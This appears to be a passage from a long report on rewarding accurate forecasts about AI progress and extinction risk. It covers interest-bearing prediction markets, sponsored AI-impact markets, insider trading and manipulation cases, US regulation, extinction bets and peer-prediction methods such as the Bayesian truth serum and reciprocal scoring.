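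The problem is worse for unlikely events. Suppose the contract sells for 20 cents when the milestone has a 5% chance. A trader betting against it pays 80 cents for a share that pays $1 if the milestone doesn't arrive. That share is worth 95 cents on average, but 80 cents in the bond would grow to 97.3 cents. Only people who put the chance below 2.7% would expect to beat the bond by betting against the milestone, while anyone who put it above 24.3% would expect to beat the bond by betting on it. If the contract sold for less than about 18 cents, even someone certain that the milestone wouldn't arrive would do better with the bond. Long-dated prices therefore tend to drift towards 50%. Traders could sell early if the price moved their way, but that requires other traders to correct the price, and they have the same reason to prefer the bond.

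One obvious remedy is to pay interest on open positions, which Kalshi began doing in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. If the share bought for 80 cents kept that price and earned 4% a year, it would earn about 16 cents of interest over five years. This would raise its expected return from 95 cents to about $1.11, and betting against the overpriced milestone would make sense again. The remedy is incomplete because the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader who buys $500 of contracts and sees the price halve earns interest on only $250. Some traders would also compare the contract with stocks, which tend to return more than a savings account.

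Too few long contracts have settled since then to show whether interest makes prices more accurate. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, the economist Caleb Maresca therefore simulated markets in which the traders were language models and the true probability was known. The contracts ran for either four days or two years, with or without interest. On the four-day contracts, the models put 74.9% of their wealth into the market. On the two-year contracts, they put in 16.9% without interest and 61.6% with it.

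The longer horizon biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of its effect on accuracy. An earlier theoretical model implied a bias of about 6 points, and a 2013 study of half a million transactions on the exchange Intrade found 4.7 to 10.9. Maresca suggests that the literature may overstate the problem. But the Intrade figures come from people trading with real money, and language models in other simulated markets have traded more rationally than people do. Two years is also short compared with the horizons in ESPAI. The result on participation seems more useful than the one on bias. A thin market is a problem even when its price is right, because nobody has much reason to look for new information.

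### Sponsored markets on AI's effects

Interest makes it less costly to hold a position, but it doesn't bring in the first traders. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026) proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists pay to attract them. A new market puts traders off because every trade moves the price a long way, and this continues until more people trade. A sponsor can offer to take either side of every bet, as Hanson's market maker does, but may then lose money on the outcome. Alternatively, the sponsor can pay other people to post offers close to the current price. Polymarket already allows this kind of sponsorship.

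The proposal contrasts sponsoring a market with paying experts to fill in a survey. The sponsor pays those who keep the market open, while the traders who set the price risk their own money. Nobody knows how much sponsorship would be enough, and the proposal calls for experiments to find out.

Most of the suggested contracts concern jobs and would settle on official US figures for employment and wages in about 830 occupations, one, two or five years ahead. A student choosing between bookkeeping and nursing could look up the expected size of each profession. Other contracts would cover benchmark scores or practical feats, such as a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If traders expected rapid progress on the benchmarks but little change in employment, that would suggest they expected employers to adopt AI slowly.

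A good contract has to pass four tests:

- **Verifiable:** anyone can check the outcome. Whether AI "caused" sales of a breakfast cereal to double fails, since nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI.
- **Stable:** the figures will still be published, and measured in the same way, when the contract ends.
- **Hard to game:** no trader can move the outcome. A rich trader might distort the sales of one product, but not national employment in a large occupation.
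- **Interesting:** enough people care to trade it.

The existing contracts on AI performance do badly on these tests. Arena's leaderboard belongs to one organisation, which could change its method, and a company can affect the ranking by choosing when to release a model. METR's time horizon has the same weakness. The employment contracts do much better, but they are further from what ESPAI measures and are a poor substitute for questions about what AI can do. An occupation can shrink because of a recession, and employers can keep workers for years after machines could replace them.

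The proposal dismisses existing contests on Metaculus for having few participants and small financial incentives. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments that its Labor Automation Tournament has a $35,000 prize pool, with $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for good comments. Metaculus also pays forecasters from the top 0.2% of its users to contribute and explain their reasoning. This only partly answers the complaint about money, since $30,000 shared among many forecasters over several questions may not pay for much research. But that sum is about a third of what ESPAI spends on flat fees, and the Good Judgment trials give little reason to think a market would use the same money better. Contestants also don't have to lock up their savings, so the long-horizon problem is milder for them.

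### Traders who already know the answer

The people who know most about AI progress work at a few companies, and some of them have apparently traded on what they know. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on OpenAI's products. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. All 13 were less than 40 hours old when the news came out. The timing suggests insider trading but doesn't show who the traders were.

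In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the engineer used an internal Google tool to look up confidential data, risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket contracts in late 2025, and made about $1.2 million. One bet was that the singer D4vd would be the year's most-searched person, when market prices implied almost no chance of it. Google said the tool was open to all its employees, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). The engineer did not enter a plea at the first court appearance, and the charges remain allegations.

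The D4vd bet also illustrates the argument for letting insiders trade. The public price was badly wrong, and someone who knew the answer had a reason to correct it. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the exchange because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If the only goal is accurate forecasts, banning the best-informed traders seems counterproductive.

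In these cases, though, the public gained very little, because learning a launch date 40 hours early, or the name of a popular singer a few weeks early, hardly helps anyone plan. Insiders also have a reason to buy slowly so that the price doesn't move until they have finished. Their trades would be more useful to the public on a question such as whether an unreleased model can already do a year's work in a laboratory, which might otherwise stay unknown for months. But AI companies most want to keep that kind of information secret.

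Insider trading harms several groups. An employer loses control of its plans, and the harm can go beyond business losses. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes well-timed bets that gave away military operations. Prosecutors have charged a US special forces soldier with betting on the raid that removed Venezuela's president, which the soldier had helped plan. The soldier pleaded not guilty. People who trade against an insider lose money however much research they do, and they may stop trading.

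Some traders can also bring about the outcome they bet on. An OpenAI executive could settle the AGI contract with a single announcement, and an engineer could delay a launch by a day. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan et al., 2026) calls this structural risk, as opposed to the informational risk of someone trading on a secret. Structural risk is more serious for forecasting because a trader who controls the outcome can change it to win the bet, whereas trading on a secret makes the price more accurate.

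### Pushing the price on purpose

A trader can also distort a price without knowing anything about the outcome or having any control over it. Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long such distortions last in an experiment on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each market to have its price pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five, or left alone. They skipped any market where the push would have cost more than 200 Mana, or about $2.

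The pushes opened a gap of ten points between the raised and lowered prices. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the distortion in two months. Markets with more traders recovered faster, reversing 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% in those with fewer traders. Prices also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question (47% against 23%), although that difference was only weakly significant.

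Rasooly and Rozzi's model offers an explanation for why meaningless price changes can last. A trader who sees a price rise from 50% to 55% may assume that somebody has learned something and leave the price alone. The more that traders rely on the price for information, the longer a meaningless change lasts. This is awkward for advocates of markets, because traders also learn each other's real information from the price. An outside forecast helps by giving traders another way to judge the new price. For AI, a regular survey of researchers could provide that forecast, so a survey and a market may be more useful together than either alone.

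The results were broadly similar in a follow-up with 110 markets in which traders could win real money. Moving a price by four points in these markets cost $15.72 on average. But the markets and the price changes were small, and a jump from 50% to 90% would probably attract more suspicion. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded questions that would settle after 2025, because very long-run markets are less typical of other platforms. They note that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate, in which case their results understate the danger for contracts on AGI.

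Larger exchanges attract manipulators with more money. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one rich, biased trader. The trader shifted the price roughly in proportion to their share of the money, and the shift lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd or were slow to learn. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for accurate markets comes from exchanges that capped each person's bets at a few thousand dollars. Under Kalshi's terms for the top-model contract, the exchange may question traders whose position on any one model exceeds $25,000, which is about a quarter of the total traded in the market in October 2026.

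A company seeking investors would benefit from pushing up the market's probability of AGI by 2030, and a campaigner might want to push up the probability of disaster. The contract on an OpenAI announcement has had only $78,000 of trading in total, so its price would be cheap for either to move.

### Who may trade under US law

The main US regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives and treats the contracts on these exchanges as swaps, a class of derivative. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026), the agency reasoned in the Google case that the contracts are swaps because their value depends on whether future events with economic consequences occur.

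The law doesn't bar AI researchers from betting on AI. Levin and colleagues explain that the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, is narrower than the rules for company shares. Traders have no general duty to reveal what they know, and trading while knowing something the public doesn't is not by itself an offence. Trading generally becomes unlawful when a person obtains confidential information by deception or uses it in breach of a duty to its source. A university researcher who has read widely and thinks the price is too low may therefore buy, but an employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results and promised to keep them secret may not trade on them.

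Employers and exchanges can set their own limits on trading by insiders. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson forbids its staff to take any position on contracts connected to the company, while OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Kalshi's rules exclude anyone who has "any influence, directly or indirectly" on the outcome. Since June 2026, Kalshi has also scored new markets for insider-trading risk and asked traders in the riskier ones for employment details, so that it can block likely insiders before they trade. Markets score higher if they concern product releases or if their outcome depends on a few people. *Kalshi Moves to Screen Potential Insiders Before Trades Are Placed* (Chepkova, 2026) gives the company's own example, a market on whether OpenAI or Anthropic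 will go public first.

Screening traders by employer would stop an OpenAI engineer with advance notice of a launch, but it might also stop a colleague in another department who understands the technology well but has no inside information. Kalshi says that in the first quarter of 2026 it opened more than 150 investigations, blocked more than 100 potential insider trades and referred more than 20 cases to law enforcement. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) also cites Kalshi but puts the number of investigations that quarter at more than 200.

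Trading from abroad may not offer much protection from US insider trading charges. The Google engineer lived in Switzerland and traded on Polymarket's international platform. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* explains that US authorities chose a New York court because of the exchange's headquarters there, the staff who created the contracts, and computers in the United States that process the blockchain's transactions. ESPAI's respondents live in many countries, so the organizers of a market open to all of them would have to consider this risk.

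The rules are still changing. In June 2026, the CFTC proposed criteria for deciding which contracts are in the public interest (PYMNTS, *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets*, 2026). In October, it excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to add event contracts to that definition (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, 2026). The agency wants to establish that it alone regulates these markets, but states are resisting. By the end of November, Polymarket was restricting some contracts in Utah after an order to stop (Gouker, *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer 'Insurance' Business With Kalshi Cover*, 2026). Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses the agency of misapplying the law to suit the industry. The next Congress may agree. Sledge (2026), in *Kalshi Is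 Cozy With Trump*, reports that it will probably investigate the exchanges.

### Stakes that the organisers supply

A survey that gives respondents their stakes would probably face fewer of these rules, though no regulator or court appears to have ruled on one. Read literally, the CFTC's reasoning could cover a promise to pay a researcher $50 if a robot wires a house by 2030, since the payment depends on a future event with economic consequences. But the researcher pays nothing, can't lose money, and has nothing to sell, so the survey looks more like a contest with prizes, such as the Metaculus tournament, than an exchange. US gambling laws also generally apply only when players risk something of value. If respondents staked their own money, as in the self-financed wagers of Lambert and colleagues, the survey would lose most of this advantage.

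Confidential information remains a problem even if the survey supplies the stakes. OpenAI's policy, as Gizmodo quotes it, forbids employees to use such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets", and a survey prize is also a personal gain. Prosecutors charged the Google engineer with wire fraud as well as commodities fraud, so a scheme outside the CFTC's rules may still carry legal risk. Respondents can also reveal secrets in an opinion survey that pays a flat fee, but rewarding accuracy gives them a reason to do so.

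The risk is greatest on questions about the coming year, because staff may already know the answers. Those are also the questions that would pay out soon enough to give respondents a track record. Organisers could reduce the conflict by letting people skip questions about their own employer, publishing only combined forecasts, and keeping the prizes small. They could also settle the near-term questions using other laboratories' tests of models that are already public, where few respondents would have inside information to use.

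## Questions that may never pay out

A trader who bets on a distant AI milestone may wait years for the money, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Suppose a survey pays $50 minus $50 times the Brier score for a forecast of whether AI will drive humanity extinct by 2050. A respondent who puts the risk at 10% can be paid only if humanity survives, and in that case an answer of 0% pays most. The formula therefore encourages everyone to say 0%, although it rewards honesty on ordinary questions. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to a firm that asks about its own risk of bankruptcy and promises to pay for accuracy after the quarter ends.

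A market has the same problem. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end, so it should trade near zero whether traders put the risk at 1% or 50%.

### Money in a much richer world

Some outcomes would leave people alive to collect but change what the money is worth to them. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against them. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump won't count.

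If a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whatever happens, both sides break even at a 20% probability of fast growth. But people who have become much richer usually care less about an extra dollar. For someone with logarithmic utility whose income has doubled by the time the bet pays, each dollar is worth half as much, and the break-even probability rises to 33%. Someone who thought the probability was 25% should therefore refuse the fast-growth side, even though the odds look favourable. The doubters should be more willing to bet than the odds suggest, because if they lost their $240,000, they would also be richer and miss it less.

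The size of the distortion depends on what happens after the first fast year. If incomes rose by 15% and then stopped, the break-even probability would be only about 22%. For someone who had lost their job to AI and had no investments, an extra dollar could be worth more than before. If it were worth twice as much, the break-even probability would be 11%. Someone who sees only the odds can't tell which of these futures the bettors had in mind.

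Bettors also have to agree on whether the event has happened. The economist Bryan Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky on whether AI will change the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044. One way for Karnofsky to win is if real world output quadruples. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the test is whether this is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan", who would have to pay. Two people who trust each other can settle a vague question this way, but thousands of survey respondents could not. For a term like AGI, they would need either a judge or a detailed definition, which might not capture the intended meaning.

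### A debt that the end of the world cancels

People can still bet on extinction if the doubter pays first. In 2017, Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes the method as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." He also announces a second bet of the same kind with Greg Colbourn, with $250 prepaid against $500.

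Let p be the probability that the world ends before the deadline. Suppose first that a dollar today and a dollar in 2030 are worth the same to anyone alive to spend them. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and repays $200 with probability 1 − p, so the bet is worth taking if

100 > 200 × (1 − p)

which means that p is above 50%. Caplan gains on average if p is below 50%. On these assumptions, the bet separates people who think doom is more likely than not from everyone else.

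Most people want some return for waiting. If a dollar today is worth G dollars on the repayment date, and the believer repays m times the original sum, the break-even probability is

p = 1 − G/m

At a return of 2% a year above inflation, G is 1.29 after 13 years and the break-even probability falls to 35%. At 5%, G is 1.89 and the probability falls to 6%. The same $100 and $200 can therefore imply a probability of 50%, 35% or 6%, depending on how the two people value money now compared with money later.

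Borrowing makes it even harder to infer beliefs from the terms. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so a believer would repay a bank loan in the same circumstances as the bet, and p doesn't affect which is the better deal. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow at 3% above inflation would owe the bank $147 in 2030 instead of $200 to Caplan, and should prefer the loan even if they were 90% sure of doom. The doubter's belief can also be irrelevant, because if Caplan would otherwise have invested the $100, that investment would be worthless after the end of the world too. When both people can easily borrow and save, the terms depend mostly on their interest rates.

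Colbourn made a larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, whose scoring of Metaculus appeared earlier. Grilo paid €10,000 in return for €20,000 about 3.7 years later if the world survived, which is equivalent to interest of about 21% a year. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn said the only loans available to him were backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10%, and worried that the rate might rise to 15%. Even at 15%, repaying a €10,000 loan would have cost about €16,700, so the bet looks worse than an expensive loan. However, the bet spared Colbourn the risk of losing the collateral, and a public bet draws attention to the cause.

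Grilo's main risk was that Colbourn might not pay. Assuming a return of 5% a year, Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if at least 60% of the repayment arrived. If only the end of the world could prevent repayment, Grilo could accept the bet at any probability of doom up to 40%. If there were also a 20% chance that Colbourn would default even if the world survived, the limit would fall to 25%, and with a 40% chance it would fall to zero. Someone who doubted that doom was likely might therefore turn down these terms because they distrusted the borrower.

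Collateral is the usual protection against default, but it defeats the purpose of the bet for the believer. A believer who sets aside €20,000 to receive €10,000 has €10,000 less to spend before the end. One commenter pointed out that Colbourn would have to lock up twice the sum received, and could instead give money to the cause straight away.

The method is also too imprecise for a survey of AI researchers. ESPAI's median answers on extinction and similar outcomes were 5% or 10%. A 5% risk spread over ten years would justify only about half a percentage point of extra interest a year, which is far smaller than the ordinary differences in interest rates due to people's credit.

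### Answers more common than expected

Other methods pay people according to what other respondents say, so nobody has to wait for the event. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

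This can reward honesty because people should treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about other people's. Suppose a survey asks whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Believers expect 35% of the other researchers to say yes, while disbelievers expect 15%. If each side knows how the other predicts, both expect to do best by telling the truth. A believer expects to earn 0.55 for saying yes and lose 0.17 for saying no, while a disbeliever expects to earn 0.04 for saying no and lose 0.13 for saying yes.

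This example assumes that everyone starts from the same background beliefs and draws the same conclusions from the same evidence, which is hardly true of AI researchers. A researcher who knows that their view is rare, and thinks that colleagues overestimate how common it is, would expect to lose points by stating it. The method also needs a short list of answers and a large group. It's hard to see how it could have rewarded good forecasting in one study of energy prices that Lehmann describes, where experts who predicted that the oil price in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, would have scored well, but those who chose the range in between would have lost points.

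Most experiments on the truth serum test a simpler approach, in which researchers tell respondents that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who knew that their answer had no consequences said they would donate 77% of their earnings, compared with 47% for people told that honesty paid. People who were really giving the money away donated 44%. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, 81% of respondents in a hypothetical vote supported a donation, compared with 66% of those told that honesty paid and 40% when the vote was real.

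These results resemble Danz and colleagues' finding that students reported more accurately when they heard only that honesty was best. Under their rule, that claim was true for anyone who wanted the best chance of the prize. But under the truth serum, it is true only if the other respondents are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs hold, which organisers can't guarantee. AI researchers could also look up the formula, and they might trust the next survey less if they found the claim was false.

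There is a little evidence about the formula itself. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. In one version they said nothing about honesty and only showed people their scores after each question, and people claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names as the survey went on. This suggests that respondents can learn from the scores, but recognising a name is much easier than estimating the risk of extinction.

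### Predicting a skilled panel

In reciprocal scoring, people predict the forecasts of a group with a good record. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate teams and paying each person for getting close to the other team's median. The hope is that each team will expect the other to research the question carefully, and so do the same.

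They tested a version of this with 1,284 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In early June 2021, everyone forecast ten figures for June 30, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy. A second group competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery for the prizes. The 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on accuracy.

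The table shows median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better. The first error column covers each person's middle estimate, and the second covers all five points of the range they gave.

| Group | People | Error, middle estimate | Error, whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (control) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
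| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both kinds of prize produced better forecasts than the lottery. For the middle estimate, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding accuracy (p = 0.40), but it did slightly worse for the whole range (p = 0.03). Karger and colleagues conclude that people can work seriously on a question even when the answer won't determine their pay. This is the best experiment on the subject because it was large and randomly assigned people to one of the two prizes or the control group.

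The study is weaker evidence about extinction. As Lehmann points out, participants were predicting the answers of experts who probably knew more than they did, rather than two similar groups predicting each other. Those experts had been promised prizes for accuracy. The right answers would also be known within a month, and anyone could look up the latest oil price. On a question about extinction, the expert panel would have no such check, and predicting its answers would be useful only if the panel knew something about the risk.

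Karger and colleagues also had two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 11 policies, and two combinations of policies, would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams broadly agreed, but they won the prize by agreeing, so their agreement can't show that they were right.

A study of unlikely events may be more relevant to extinction. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues found that people estimated low probabilities better when they were paid according to how close they came to a combined forecast than when they were simply asked. Payments based on the Brier score improved the estimates by about as much. Such a study can still only use events that researchers can check.

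### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market pays traders according to what a later trader says. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which people state a probability one after another, and each can see all the earlier reports. The market has a small chance of closing after each report. When it closes, the last report is used in place of the outcome, and the last few people receive a flat fee.

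Everyone else is paid for improving on the previous report, using the logarithmic rule. If a trader moves the forecast from q to q′ and the final report is r, the trader receives

b × [r × ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q))]

If b is $100, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns $16.70 if the final report is 80%, and loses $8.70 if it is 50%. To pay about 30 traders by this formula and 10 by the flat fee, the organisers would give the market a 1 in 40 chance of closing after each report.

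The final trader has seen everyone's forecast and so should have the best estimate. Traders gain when the final report is both confident and close to their own, so someone near the end might exaggerate to push the final report towards certainty. If at least ten more people with evidence of their own are still to come, one exaggeration should have little effect. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough people between a trader and the final one, honesty is the trader's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

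The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral, reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and have independent pieces of evidence. AI researchers have mostly read the same papers and seen the same models, so the tenth opinion may add very little. Honest reporting is also not the only stable outcome. If everyone repeats the first number, nobody can gain by doing otherwise. The design pays traders nothing in that case, which makes this outcome unattractive but still possible.

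Two experiments have compared simpler self-resolving markets with ordinary ones. In one, Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade play money on the share of black balls in an urn while they watched draws from it. Markets that closed at a random moment and paid out at the closing price were as accurate as markets that paid out on the true share. But very few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so those in the self-resolving markets may have traded as if they were in ordinary ones.

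Slamka and colleagues ran the other experiment with only 78 people, split among an ordinary market and three kinds of self-resolving market, which paid out based on their own prices. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Lehmann is more worried by the large errors in all the groups. On yes/no questions, the self-resolving markets did no better than chance, and even the ordinary market was not clearly better than guessing. If the traders knew almost nothing about the answers, how they were paid could hardly have made much difference.

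Lehmann still thinks the early results look good and suggests trying such markets on an existing play-money site, where traders are more experienced and more likely to look for ways to exploit the rules. Srinivasan and colleagues also say the most important next step is to test their design.

### Guessing what other people will say

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward people for guessing other people's answers, regardless of their own beliefs. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% but expects a panel of superforecasters to say 0.5%. If the researcher is paid only for matching the panel, they should answer 0.5%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters also care about the truth, so they report a weighted average of the two numbers. With equal weights, the researcher would say 5.25%. If the prize mattered nine times as much as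 the truth, they would say 1.45%. Larger prizes may encourage more research, but they also move this researcher's answer further from their own view.

In that model, the two numbers normally agree, because everyone's evidence is unbiased and people expect others to see roughly what they see. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the same point informally. If all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on. Karger and colleagues add that one forecaster known to work hard can be enough, because if the prize depends on everybody matching, the others have to work hard too to match that person.

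This argument is convincing for the oil price, but people who disagree about AI risk often know that they disagree, and they can predict each other's answers without changing their minds. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a biased answer from a panel with an excellent record. But superforecasters have underestimated progress on AI tests before, so a researcher has some reason to think them too cautious about AI, despite their good record on elections.

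Private information raises a similar problem. A researcher who has seen an unpublished result would lose money by using it if the panel hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That is correct if their searches are independent, but the payment depends on the team's median, and one person's discovery won't move the median much unless that person convinces the others. This is why Karger and colleagues want large teams that share what they find.

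People can also collude. Gao and colleagues had online workers play a repeated game that paid them for matching each other's reports, and the workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. The game made cheating unusually easy and honesty required no work, so a one-off survey with anonymous teams should do better. In a task that did require work, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee found that people betting on others' answers gathered more evidence than people paid a flat fee, but less than people betting on the truth.

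So far, the evidence shows that these payments can make people work harder when effort would help them find the answer, but not that they improve forecasts of events nobody knows how to estimate. Lehmann does not yet recommend using them, and argues that they would need to outperform simply asking people what they think.

Asking people to predict others' answers is also a poor way to find out what a profession believes. In *Metasurvey*, Grace (2016) invited readers to guess the median answers to AI Impacts' first survey, which was then under way. Grace cited a survey in which philosophers predicted their colleagues' views on thirty questions and got the leading view wrong on four. If AI researchers know each other's views no better, their guesses can't replace their own answers.

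### Asking a later panel

Organisers can also settle a question by asking a group of people, on a fixed date, what has happened. The respondents need no stake in the result, so they have less reason to guess what others will say. LEAP uses this method for AGI, which counts as having arrived if a majority of the panel says so.

In LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability.

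In November 2025, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 10, or 25%. Another panellist may be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both should answer 25%, even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

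The right answer also depends on the scoring. The first panellist should say 25% if the organisers penalise squared errors, but 10% if they penalise absolute errors, because the share will most likely be 10%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one panellist admitted to answering with a probability instead.

According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the criticism of its wording, and the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. A co-author defended the question because the organisers can score the forecasts against the later vote, and because a panel's combined judgement should be better than one person's. Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but the critics were right that the answers can't show what each expert believes. The correction doesn't affect the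 other 17 questions.

The remedy is to ask people for both their own answers and their predictions of the survey's results. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, an online exercise, had separate boxes for people's own answers and their guesses at the mean and median response. A LEAP survey could pay panellists for accurate guesses but not for their own probabilities. Researchers could then score the guesses as forecasts and report the probabilities as opinions.

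Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using later surveys to judge present policies. Each year, a survey would ask whether decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years earlier had gone too far or not far enough, and sponsored markets would let people bet on future answers. For example, traders today could bet on what people in 2045 will say about climate policy between 2015 and 2025. Christiano suggests starting with markets on the following year's survey and then extending them to later surveys. He thinks a philanthropist could pay for the whole scheme with a few million dollars.

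The same method could settle a bet on whether AI researchers in 2045 will think their predecessors worried too much about extinction. But the survey could only take place if humanity survived, and survivors may underestimate a danger they escaped. Near misses and later research might correct some of this bias. The market's price would still be a forecast of the survivors' opinion, and it would leave out the outcomes in which humanity went extinct.

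Forecasters can get a result sooner by predicting how one well-informed person will change their mind. In Ought's *Competition*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a forecast of when most AGI researchers would agree with certain safety concerns. Contestants posted evidence and arguments, and predicted what Shah's forecast would be after reading them. The organisers needed only Shah's revised forecast to choose a winner, so nobody had to wait for the researchers to agree. But contestants could help make their own predictions come true by persuading Shah.

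A market settled by survey also depends on the quality of that survey. In Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, traders forecast researchers' average estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction. The market was to resolve to the mean of all sound surveys held that year, weighted by sample size. If there were none, its creator might survey people at a machine-learning conference.

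The market's creator ran a survey at ICLR 2025 and got 21 answers, with a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. In January 2026, the creator proposed settling the market on this survey if nobody produced another within a few weeks. The rules left open whether to use each survey's mean or median, and the creator chose the mean, which nearly doubled the result. With so few answers, changing one from 10% to 100% would have raised the mean by more than four percentage points.
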